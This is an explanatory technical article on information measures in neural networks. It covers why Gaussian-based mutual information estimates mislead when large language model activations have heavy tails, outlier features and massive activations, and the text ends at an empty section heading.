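# Gaussian assumptions and heavy-tailed activations in information measures of neural networks

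## What information measures are and why neural networks need estimators

Information measures quantify uncertainty and the dependence between variables. The best known are entropy and mutual information. They come from information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Researchers use them to study how much information a neural network layer retains about its input, how training changes that amount, and whether two parts of a network carry the same information.

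Anyone with access to a neural network can read the exact values of its activations, the numbers it computes for a given input. But information measures depend on a whole probability distribution, which researchers know only through samples. Every published figure therefore comes from an estimator, a procedure that uses samples and assumptions to produce a number. Researchers often assume that activations follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Activations in large language models do not, since a few are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest.

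### Entropy and mutual information

Suppose a network receives one of four pictures, each with probability 1/4: a black cat, a white cat, a black dog or a white dog. Someone trying to guess the picture needs two yes-or-no questions (is it a cat? is it black?), and the entropy of the picture is 2 bits. For any discrete variable X with probabilities p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all the values X can take. If the four pictures had probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy would drop to 1.75 bits, because a good guesser would ask about the common picture first and often finish early. Natural logarithms in place of log₂ give the answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

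Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T).

Here the conditional entropy H(X|T) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once T is known. Suppose T is a unit in the network that outputs 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. Knowing T still leaves two possible pictures, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so T carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information about the picture. If the unit instead gives the wrong output 11% of the time, the mutual information is easier to calculate with the variables swapped, as H(T) − H(T|X), which gives the same result. The output has 1 bit of entropy, and about 0.5 bits remain once the picture is known, so the mutual information is about 0.5 bits.

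Continuous variables need a more general definition of mutual information. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard one, the average of log[p(x,t) / (p(x)p(t))]. The ratio compares how often a pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the variables were independent. The average is zero exactly when they are independent.

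### Invariance, processing and differential entropy

If the cat unit produced −300 and 7 instead of 0 and 1, it would still carry 1 bit, because an invertible transformation of either variable leaves mutual information unchanged. This property is called invariance. The data processing inequality, which also covers transformations that cannot be undone, is that I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;T) if Y depends on X only through T. For example, a later layer that computes its output from the cat unit alone cannot recover the animal's colour. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* uses the inequality to prove invariance. Neither applying an invertible transformation nor undoing it can raise the information. Undoing it restores the original variable, and with it the original information, so applying it cannot have lowered the information either.

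Much of the appeal of mutual information for studying networks comes from its invariance. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal et al., 2019) points out that mutual information could allow comparisons between architectures with very different internal values.

Differential entropy has no such invariance. It carries the entropy formula over to a continuous density by replacing the sum with an integral,

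h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx,

and the result depends on the units of X. A variable spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a differential entropy of 0 bits. Squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1/2 and the value is −1 bit, which no discrete entropy could be. Stretch it to 1,000, as a change from metres to millimetres would, and the value is about 10 bits. In general, multiplying a variable by a adds log₂|a|, and multiplying all d coordinates of a vector by a adds d times that. Doubling every coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional vector therefore adds 4,096 bits, although anyone could undo the doubling.

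Mutual information does not change when T is rescaled. Where the densities exist and the terms are finite, I(X;T) = h(X) + h(T) − h(X,T), and rescaling T shifts h(T) and h(X,T) by the same amount, so the shifts cancel. An estimate loses this cancellation if its error is larger in one of those two terms than in the other.

### Hidden layers, tokens and the residual stream

In the simplest kind of network, each layer multiplies the previous layer's vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and passes every coordinate through an activation function. Common choices are tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

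Large language models are transformers, which start by turning each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. The running total for a token is called its residual stream, and in a large model it has thousands of coordinates. In each layer, attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's, while a feedforward block works on each token separately. Because layers add to the stream, a very large value that one layer writes into a coordinate stays there until a later layer cancels it.

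Both kinds of network are normally deterministic once trained, in that the same input always produces the same activations. (A chatbot's varying answers come from random sampling at the very end, after the last layer.)

### Why the true value is usually infinite

When a network is deterministic and its input is continuous, the mutual information between the input and a hidden unit can be infinite. Let X be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let a hidden unit compute h = 2X. Knowing which half of its range h falls in gives 1 bit of information about X, knowing which quarter gives 2 bits, and knowing which of 1,024 equal intervals gives 10 bits. The exact value of h determines X to every decimal place, so the number of bits has no limit and I(X;h) is infinite.

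The general proof follows the same route. Mutual information is the largest value (strictly, the supremum) that cutting the two variables into cells can produce. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) takes a region where a function links two continuous variables, cuts it into n cells of equal probability, and shows that the information grows without limit as n does. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, restate a theorem by Amjad and Geiger about neural networks. It requires an input with a continuous density, at least in part, and an activation function that either has a strictly positive slope everywhere, like tanh, or stretches and shrinks distances only by bounded factors, like leaky ReLU (a ReLU that scales negative numbers down instead of erasing them). The information between the input and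 every layer is then infinite for almost all weights, even when the layer is narrower than the input.

Information is generally infinite, but plain ReLU can be an exception because it maps all negative inputs to zero. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) constructs a ReLU network that has finite information for this reason, and notes that trained classifiers often come close to mapping each class to a single point.

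One way to avoid infinite values is to treat a dataset of n examples as the complete set of possible inputs, which limits the information to at most log₂ n bits. But in a tanh network, different inputs produce different activations for almost all weights, so, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy stress, the true value is log₂ n in every layer, whatever the network has learned. Saxe and colleagues saw this in practice with a dataset of 4,096 inputs. When they measured activations at the computer's full numerical precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits (log₂ 4,096), and only the highest and smallest layers of the tanh network dipped near the end of training. Similarly, the information is finite in language models because text is discrete, but wherever different prompts lead to different vectors, it equals the entropy of the prompts, which depends only on the text.

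A published value that is finite and changes during training must therefore depend partly on how it was measured, through the bin width, the amount of added noise, or the density model. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) calls estimation in deterministic networks "an ill-posed problem" and interprets the resulting values as descriptions of how the activations are arranged in space, which vary with the chosen estimator. The long dispute over whether networks compress their inputs during training is largely about this dependence on the estimator.

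Bins and noise that exist only in the analysis also cost mutual information the two properties that made it attractive. Saxe and colleagues show the loss of invariance with a network of one hidden unit, which multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Dividing w₁ by some number c and multiplying w₂ by c leaves the network's output exactly as it was. But if the analyst adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the hidden unit, and the input is Gaussian with variance 1, then the information is

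½ log₂(1 + w₁²/(c²σ²)).

With w₁ and σ both equal to 1, this gives 0.5 bits for c = 1, about 3.3 bits for c = 1/10, and less than 0.01 bits for c = 10, although all three networks compute the same function.

The data processing inequality fails for a similar reason. The analyst adds fresh noise at each layer, and the noise added at one layer does not carry over to the next. If a second layer multiplies the first layer's output by ten, the same formula gives 0.5 bits at the first layer and 3.3 at the second, even though the second layer receives no new information about the input.

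### Heavy tails

Since a finite value depends on scale, it matters whether activations have a typical scale. A variable is heavy-tailed if it takes extreme values far more often than a Gaussian with the same spread. The usual summary statistic is kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Every Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. The fourth power gives extreme values a lot of weight, so a higher kurtosis usually indicates heavier tails.

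Student's t distribution is a convenient comparison. It is bell-shaped, but its tails shrink much more slowly than a Gaussian's. A parameter called the degrees of freedom sets how slowly they shrink, with fewer degrees of freedom giving heavier tails.

| Distribution | Kurtosis | Chance of a value more than five standard deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | about 1 in 1.7 million |
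| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9 | about 1 in 750 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | infinite | about 1 in 310 |

In a vector of 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates, a value beyond five standard deviations would appear about once in 400 vectors. If the coordinates instead followed a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, each vector would contain about five such values.

Kurtosis is hard to measure in heavy-tailed data. The kurtosis of a sample of n values is at most about n, and it approaches that limit when one value is far larger in magnitude than the rest. So a kurtosis of 900 from a sample of 1,000 activations mostly reflects one activation.

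### What an estimator has to assume

Estimating an information measure requires choosing a density model, a scale, a noise level and a sample size, though software often sets some of these by default. A few extreme values can make any of these choices unsuitable. For example, adding a single activation of 1,000 to 999 activations drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 raises the sample standard deviation to about 32.

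If the density model is a Gaussian, the estimate depends on the sample variance. The one extreme value raises this variance from about 1 to about 1,000, which raises the estimated differential entropy by about 5 bits, even though the other 999 values are unchanged.

Binning errs in the opposite direction, because an extreme value lowers the entropy estimate. Thirty equal-width bins between the smallest and largest of the 999 ordinary values give an entropy of a little over 4 bits. If the same thirty bins are stretched to reach 1,000, each is about 33 wide, so all the ordinary values land in one bin and the entropy falls to about 0.01 bits. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) describes another cause of this collapse towards zero, which is bins wider than the gaps between clusters of activations.

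The standard deviation of the activations is a natural scale for the noise. If the noise is a tenth of that standard deviation, the ordinary values carry about 3.3 bits without the extreme value. Including the extreme value makes the standard deviation, and therefore the noise, about 32 times larger, and the ordinary values then carry about 0.07 bits.

A small sample may contain none of the extreme values. If one input in 10,000 produces such a value, a sample of 1,000 inputs will miss it about nine times in ten, so two researchers who follow the same procedure can get very different answers. Collecting more data helps, but the amount needed can become impractical. Foresti and colleagues list this among the basic barriers to estimation, since the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information. They also compared several families of estimators on a wide range of test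 problems and found "no universal winner", since each family beat the others on some of them.

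## How far real activations are from Gaussian

Large language models do not produce Gaussian activations, although researchers had good reason to expect them. A unit in a hidden layer starts from a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, called its pre-activation. In a large model this sum has thousands of terms, and by the central limit theorem, a sum of many small, weakly dependent terms is close to Gaussian.

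### Where the Gaussian expectation comes from

Formal versions of the argument let the network's width (the number of units per layer) go to infinity. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues, 2018) traces them to Radford Neal, who proved in 1996 that networks with one hidden layer and suitably scaled random weights have a Gaussian limit. Others extended the result to deeper networks in 2018.

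These theorems assume a fixed input and random weights, so they describe how one unit's value varies across many untrained networks given the same input. An information measure is instead computed for one trained network, with fixed weights and varying inputs. The central limit theorem could still apply there if the terms of each sum were weakly dependent across inputs. But training makes many units respond to the same patterns, and it gives some of them much larger weights than others.

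Even with random weights, the limit is only exact at infinite width. Vladimirova and colleagues describe the tails at finite width with a parameter θ, for which

P(|X| ≥ x) ≤ a exp(−x^(1/θ)).

The tail parameter θ is 1/2 for a Gaussian and 1 for an exponential distribution, and larger values allow heavier tails. Units in layer ℓ provably have θ = ℓ/2. The first layer is Gaussian, the second has exponential tails, and by the fourth the tails shrink only as fast as exp(−√x). The tails get heavier with depth because a value in layer ℓ depends on products of ℓ random weights, and a product of several Gaussian numbers is extreme far more often than a single Gaussian number. The theorem applies only to activation functions that keep growing in at least one direction, such as ReLU, and not to bounded functions such as tanh. *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*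 (2021) extends the finding to other weight distributions.

The theorem describes only the far tail, and width determines how much of the distribution the tail affects. If every layer has n ReLU units, Gaussian weights and no biases, the kurtosis in layer ℓ is 3(1 + 5/n)^(ℓ−1). At layer 100, this is about 376 for a width of 100 but only 4.9 for a width of 1,000. For 32 layers of width 4,096, typical of a smaller language model, it is 3.1, close to the Gaussian value of 3. A simulation in *Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019) also shows heavier tails in deeper layers, but the simulated network narrows from 1,000 units to 10, so depth is not the only cause.

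Wolinski and Arbel (2022), in *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks*, tested whether pre-activations are Gaussian by sending one image through 100-layer networks with 10,000 random draws of the weights. Their test rejected the Gaussian at widths of 10, 100 and 1,000 with ReLU, but only at a width of 10 with tanh. A test with 10,000 samples detects small deviations, so the ReLU pre-activations could still be close to Gaussian at width 1,000.

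A wide network with random weights would have nearly Gaussian activations, so the extreme values in language models must come mostly from training. They depend strongly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a kurtosis of 140 for models trained with Adam, the standard choice for language models, 70 with the related RMSProp, and about 3 with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Adam and RMSProp scale the update of each weight separately, which can favour individual coordinates, whereas SGD applies one learning rate to all of them. The SGD result is the best evidence that a trained transformer can have Gaussian-looking activations. However, it doesn't show that the activations are jointly Gaussian, as the Gaussian formula requires, because coordinates can each have a kurtosis of 3 without being jointly Gaussian.

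### Three departures that need different remedies

High kurtosis can come from smooth heavy tails, outlier features or massive activations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

In a smooth heavy tail, such as that of Student's t distribution, magnitudes range from ordinary to extreme without a gap. A density model with heavier tails can describe such data, as can a transformation that compresses the extreme values of each coordinate.

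An outlier feature is a coordinate of the hidden vector that is unusually large across many tokens. Outlier features can make pooled activations heavy-tailed even if every coordinate is exactly Gaussian. For example, if 10 of 4,096 Gaussian coordinates have a standard deviation of 20 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1, the pooled values have a kurtosis of about 300. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation before pooling removes this effect.

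A massive activation occurs in a few coordinates at a few tokens, and its value hardly varies with the input. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports one in LLaMA2-13B, an open model from Meta, where it appears only at the first token. Across 100 sequences, its value was −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, or about 1% of its size, while the median magnitude in the same layer was about 0.4. Such values are closer to a rare second component, with its own narrow distribution, than to the end of a smooth tail. In sequences of 4,096 tokens, that one value per sequence would give its coordinate a standard deviation of about 20 and a kurtosis of about 4,000, even if all the other values were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. A t distribution would fit such data badly, because it would predict many values between 20 and 1,000. Analysing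 the first token separately removes the problem and leaves out only one token in 4,096 from the main analysis.

The same experiments show that massive activations carry very little information about the input, though the network cannot work without them. In LLaMA2-7B, setting four of them to zero cut average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, with results close to guessing on several tests. Setting them to their average values, which removes only their small variations, left accuracy at 68.94%. Yet these coordinates have by far the largest variances in a covariance matrix computed over all tokens.

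### How researchers discovered them

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) with first identifying a few coordinates of GPT-2 with extremely large activations. *BERT Busters* (2021) described outlier dimensions in Google's earlier language model BERT. In a medium-sized BERT trained from scratch for that paper, the outliers began to emerge after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the training loss began to fall off. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked such dimensions to how often tokens occur in the training data.

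Interest in outliers grew because of quantisation, which saves memory by storing each number in 8 or 4 bits. One huge value makes a quantiser's steps too coarse, just as it makes equal-width bins too wide. In 2022 Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced LLM.int8(), which finds the outlier features and quantises only the other features to 8 bits. According to *QUIK* (2023), outlier features can be up to 100 times larger than other features, and within each layer they stay in the same place whatever the text.

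Dettmers and colleagues called a coordinate an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeded 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues required this definition to hold in more than 90 of 100 sequences, and found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these coordinates had massive activations, which they defined separately as activations with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

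### Sizes in recent open models

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 versions of recent open models on the same 5,000 texts (about 19.5 million tokens). Twenty of the versions had massive activations by the definition above. The table shows their measurements at a representative layer of some of the newer models. The median is over the coordinates of the token with the peak, and the ratio is the peak divided by that median.

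| Model | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (instruction-tuned) | 696,320 | 31.2 | about 22,300 |
| Gemma 3 4B (instruction-tuned) | 245,760 | 86.5 | about 2,800 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | about 7,200 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | about 2,800 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | about 5,600 |
| Ling-mini (after 20 trillion tokens) | 10,240 | 1.32 | about 7,800 |
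| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | about 2,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | about 280 |

Model size does not predict these numbers well. Peaks usually grow with the number of parameters within a family, but Gemma 3 27B has a peak almost 400 times that of Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of its feedforward weights. Its peak is 23 times lower than that of Qwen3-32B, a conventional model of similar size. A second pair differed by a factor of 14, but two pairs are too few to separate the effect of architecture from differences in training.

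The sizes of the largest values also support the idea of a separate component. At the chosen layer of Qwen3-32B, the ten largest magnitudes are all 35,328, and the hundredth largest is still 34,304. Only 1% of all values exceed 11.7. In a large sample from a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the largest value would typically be four or five times the hundredth largest.

How far activations are from Gaussian depends on the layer as well as the model. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in layer 2 of 32 and last until layer 30. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) places their origin in layer 7 for both Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and Qwen3-14B, which has 40. The pattern is different in newer hybrid models, which replace most of the usual attention layers with linear attention, a kind that needs less computation and compresses earlier tokens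 into a memory of fixed size. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks immediately before the remaining full attention layers. When full attention layers are rare, the values fall back between the peaks, so a measurement a few layers away can miss most of the effect. The pattern recurred in 12 public models with between 1.2 billion and 397 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear.

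### How a network produces a massive activation

In LLaMA2-7B the process starts with attention in the first layers. A language model processes text from left to right, so the first token can attend only to itself, and attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this map turns the token's vector towards one direction, s, largely regardless of the token's meaning. In the seven models they tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them in later positions, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

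A feedforward block then amplifies the component along s. The block multiplies its input h by two weight matrices, passes one result through a smooth activation function, and multiplies the two results together coordinate by coordinate. A third matrix maps the product back to the residual stream. For the tokens in question, the activation function leaves its input almost unchanged, so the output is a product of two linear functions of h. In the coordinates that become massive, it is approximately

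λ(s·h)²,

where λ is a large constant that depends on the coordinate. Tripling the component along s therefore multiplies the output by nine. Since s is nearly the same for all of these coordinates, they become massive together and in almost fixed proportions.

Shi and colleagues found that the jump in Qwen3-4B happens in layer 7. The normalisation step before that layer's feedforward block enlarges the first token more than the others, and the block then amplifies it much further. Not all models show a sudden jump. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that the values build up gradually over many layers in Phi-2 and OPT, and Chen and colleagues saw gradual growth in Gemma and Qwen3.5.

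Once a block writes a massive activation into the residual stream, the stream carries it forward. In the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined, later blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so it barely changes. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks add a value of similar size and opposite sign, which cancels the massive activation before the model predicts the next token.

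Later layers could in principle remove the value much earlier. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why they don't. In four models with up to 2.56 billion parameters, most of the weight matrices that take input from the residual stream respond unusually weakly to the massive coordinates, which leaves a layer no basis for correcting them. The matrices that write to the stream still add to these coordinates. When the researchers forced one of the input matrices to respond to all coordinates equally, the massive activations shrank but survived, and other matrices became less responsive instead.

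### From massive activations to attention sinks

Most current models apply RMSNorm before each attention or feedforward block. It divides a token's vector by its length and multiplies it by √d, where d is the number of coordinates, so no coordinate can then exceed √d. In LLaMA2-13B, the first token's vector has 5,120 coordinates, including two massive values with magnitudes of about 1,278 and 788. Before the learned scaling factors are applied, normalisation reduces these to about 61 and 38, and a typical value of 0.4 to about 0.02. This removes almost everything specific to the token, so the attention layer receives nearly the same vector whatever the first word was.

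Attention heads can use that constant vector as a default target. Each head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens and converts the scores into weights that sum to one, so it must assign weight even when there is nothing useful to retrieve. Because the first token's key is almost the same in every prompt, training can align a head's queries with it. The first token then becomes an attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention though it carries little meaning. Shi and colleagues found that sinks start in the layer right after the one where massive activations emerge.

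Massive activations are only one way to produce an attention sink, so a researcher who observes a sink cannot assume that the activations behind it are massive. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. Their standard model had a peak activation of 3,818 and a sink ratio, a measure of how common sinks are, of 46%. When they replaced normalisation with a bounded function that acts on each coordinate separately, the peak fell to 153, but the sink ratio rose to 61%.

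### When they appear during training

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tracked how massive activations develop in Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. In the 410-million-parameter model, the three coordinates that end up largest are already the three largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. Which coordinates these are depends on the random seed, and three training runs that differed only in their seed had none of their top three in common.

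The gap between these coordinates and the rest takes longer to develop. Early in training, when the magnitudes at the sink token are ranked, each is only slightly larger than the next. By the end, the largest ratio between neighbouring values is about 17. The same network can start with something like a smooth tail and finish with a separate group of massive activations, so a density model that suits an early checkpoint may not suit a late one.

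Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, limits how large activations become. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak activation is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak. In the 7-billion-parameter experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, turning weight decay off raised the peak from 3,818 to 12,275 and made predictions slightly worse. The effect of longer training is less consistent. Doubling the training data in the same experiments lowered the peak to 1,848, but in Ling-mini the peak rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

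### Function or artefact

Researchers disagree about whether transformers need massive activations or whether these are a by-product of how transformers are built. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that massive activations are a by-product. When they added a second normalisation step at the end of each block, the peak activation fell from 3,818 to 520. In a variant that normalised only the queries and keys at the input to attention, it fell to 92. Neither change worsened perplexity, a measure of prediction error in language modelling, which was 9.8 and 10.0 respectively, compared with 10.1 in the standard model.

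Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, reached the opposite conclusion with an architecture that splits the residual stream in two. Layers can overwrite one stream, while the other, protected stream only accumulates results and supplies the model's final output. An outlier concentrated on the first token still appeared in the protected stream, at both 160 million and 290 million parameters. This suggests that massive activations don't arise only because a single stream serves both purposes. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream made the outlier more concentrated.

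Vemula's comparison model weakens this conclusion. Normalising queries and keys in an ordinary transformer almost eliminated the concentration on the first token, and perplexity stayed in the same narrow range. The outliers in these experiments are also much smaller than those in large models. The average magnitude of the largest coordinate was 28 times the median across coordinates in the standard 290-million-parameter model, and 7 times in the protected stream.

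Deleting massive activations from trained networks also suggests that they serve a function. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) set the four largest activations of a small GPT model to zero. Accuracy fell from 63% to 26%, and the share of predictions that survived a deliberate attack on the input fell from 59% to 2%. Zeroing four random activations had little effect. They also found massive activations in image classifiers without any attention, so attention sinks cannot be the whole explanation. In hybrid models, Su and colleagues deleted four coordinates at the input to each full attention layer, which reduced average accuracy by 22% to 64% relative to the intact models.

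Deleting these values shows that a finished network depends on them, but not that a network trained without them would be worse, and the retraining experiments suggest that it need not be. Massive activations may also be more useful during training than afterwards. McClendon and colleagues confirmed that a larger overall magnitude at the sink token weakens the gradient that reaches it, which could keep training stable at a token that many later tokens attend to. Most plausibly, standard transformers do use massive activations, but other designs can do the same job with much smaller values.

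### Designs and optimisers that reduce the outliers

Gated attention, one such design, multiplies each attention head's output by a number that depends on the input, so a head with nothing to contribute can output almost zero without a sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites results by Qiu and colleagues for a model with 15 billion parameters, in which gating cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average peak activation from about 1,053 to about 94. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in models of about one million parameters, which may be too small to show it. Su and colleagues found that gating the full attention layers in hybrid models made the peaks much smaller but did not remove them.

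Several other changes to attention have had mixed results. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave attention extra learned keys and values to serve as constants, and the trained models did not develop massive activations. A modified softmax that lets attention weights reach exactly zero had helped earlier models such as BERT, but *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (2024) found that the original version did not carry over to models that predict the next token, and proposed a variant that does. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues cut each attention head's size from 128 to 8, the peak activation fell from 3,818 to 291, but perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 11.3.

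Changing the optimiser or its settings can reduce outlier features without any change to the architecture. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reduced them in models with 130 million parameters in three ways: a lower learning rate, a larger value of the constant that stabilises Adam's division by gradient size, and an optimiser called SOAP, which does not treat each coordinate separately. In the largest test that McClendon and colleagues cite, Park and colleagues replaced Adam with an optimiser chosen to avoid favouring individual coordinates. Their model, which had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, did not develop the usual outliers.

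Engineers can also remove outliers from a finished model by rotating its residual stream, which *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) does without changing the model's output. Rotation spreads a large value across many coordinates. A value of 1,278 spread evenly over 5,120 coordinates becomes about 18 in each. But the vector's length stays the same, and *OffQ* (2026) reports that rotated activations still have a large variance. Rotation can therefore be misleading for information measures, because each coordinate may look much closer to Gaussian while the first token's vector remains as far from the others as before.

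## What the Gaussian formula gets wrong when activations are heavy-tailed

The cheapest way to estimate mutual information is to assume that the variables are jointly Gaussian, because their covariances then determine it completely. For two variables with correlation ρ, the information in nats is

I_G = −½ log(1 − ρ²).

A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.14 nats, 0.9 gives 0.83 and 0.99 gives 1.96, and the value grows without limit as ρ approaches 1 or −1. For two vectors X and Y, the formula uses determinants of covariance matrices:

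I_G = ½ log( |Σ_X| |Σ_Y| / |Σ_XY| ),

where Σ_XY is the covariance matrix of all the coordinates of X and Y together. A method called canonical correlation analysis gives the same number. It finds the weighted sum of X's coordinates and the weighted sum of Y's coordinates that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on. Each pair with correlation ρᵢ contributes −½ log(1 − ρᵢ²).

*Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) compared nine estimators of mutual information on forty problems with known answers. Canonical correlation analysis, which uses the Gaussian formula, was the most effective when the variables were jointly Gaussian. Even then, large vectors need a lot of data. For independent Gaussian vectors with m and n coordinates, the true mutual information is zero, but the estimate from N samples averages about mn/(2N) nats. With two 4,096-dimensional vectors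 and a million tokens, that is about 8 nats.

The formula also gives finite answers where the true value is infinite. Suppose a unit outputs the cube of a Gaussian input. The output determines the input exactly, so the information is infinite. But the formula measures how nearly linear the relationship is. The correlation is about 0.77, so the formula gives 0.46 nats.

### Where the error comes from

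Among all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the highest differential entropy. The negentropy J(X) is the amount by which a variable falls short of that maximum, so h(X) = h_G(X) − J(X), where h_G is the entropy of a Gaussian with the same covariance. Negentropy is never negative, and it is zero only for a Gaussian. Substituting this into I(X;Y) = h(X) + h(Y) − h(X,Y) gives

I(X;Y) = I_G + J(X,Y) − J(X) − J(Y).

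The true information is therefore the Gaussian value, plus the joint negentropy, minus the two marginal negentropies (those of X and Y taken separately).

Cardoso (2022), in *Independent component analysis in the light of Information Geometry*, derives the same equation differently, by simplifying the joint distribution in two steps. One step makes the variables independent and the other makes them Gaussian. Either order leads to the same final distribution and the same total divergence. Making the variables independent first gives divergences of I(X;Y) and then J(X) + J(Y), while making them Gaussian first gives J(X,Y) and then I_G.

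The formula gives a lower bound if either X or Y is Gaussian. J(X,Y) is at least as large as the larger of J(X) and J(Y), because dropping variables cannot make a distribution easier to tell apart from a Gaussian. The formula therefore overestimates by at most the smaller of the two marginal negentropies, which is zero if either variable is Gaussian. Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde (2025), in *ML-PWS*, relied on this when they fed a Gaussian signal into a simulated nonlinear system. The formula's estimate stayed below the true information throughout, and fell further below it as they made the system more nonlinear.

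When neither variable is Gaussian, the Gaussian formula can overestimate or underestimate the mutual information. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010) corrected the claim, made in a widely used 2004 paper by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, that a covariance matrix alone sets a lower limit on the information. The original proof had found a stationary point that is generally a saddle point, not a minimum. The 2010 counterexample puts almost all of the data at a single point and a small fraction ε in a narrow cloud elsewhere. As the cloud shrinks, the correlation approaches 1, but the information cannot exceed the entropy of the choice between point and cloud, which goes to zero with ε. Foster and Grassberger thought this unlikely to come up in practice, "except for outliers", but outliers of this kind are routine in large language models.

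The identity also implies that multiplying a coordinate by a constant does not change the formula's error, because it changes neither the coordinate's correlations nor its negentropy. An outlier feature therefore does not make the formula less accurate if its values are Gaussian, however large their scale. Rotating a whole vector changes neither the value of the vector formula nor the vector's negentropy, so rotations like those in QuaRot do not change the error of the vector estimate.

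### A shared outlier looks like strong dependence

If X and Y are independent Gaussians with variance 1, adding 1,000 to both on the same one token in a thousand raises each variance from 1 to 1,000 and their covariance from 0 to 999. The correlation is then 0.999, and the Gaussian formula gives about 3.11 nats of mutual information.

The true value is about 0.008 nats. Y says almost perfectly whether the current token is the unusual one, and nothing else about X. A yes-or-no fact with probability 1/1,000 has an entropy of

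−0.001 log 0.001 − 0.999 log 0.999 ≈ 0.0079 nats,

so that is all the two variables can share. The formula is too high by a factor of about 400. In terms of the identity, each variable has a negentropy of about 3.45 nats and the pair has about 3.79, so the correction is 3.79 − 3.45 − 3.45, or about −3.10 nats.

LLaMA2-13B has two massive coordinates, with magnitudes of about 1,278 and 788 at the first token. Suppose that a sequence has 4,096 tokens and that the two coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1 at every other token. The Gaussian formula gives a mutual information of 2.35 nats, but the true value is about 0.002. Under this formula, any two coordinates that become massive at the same tokens will appear to share a lot of information, regardless of how they are related at other tokens.

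### An unshared outlier hides dependence

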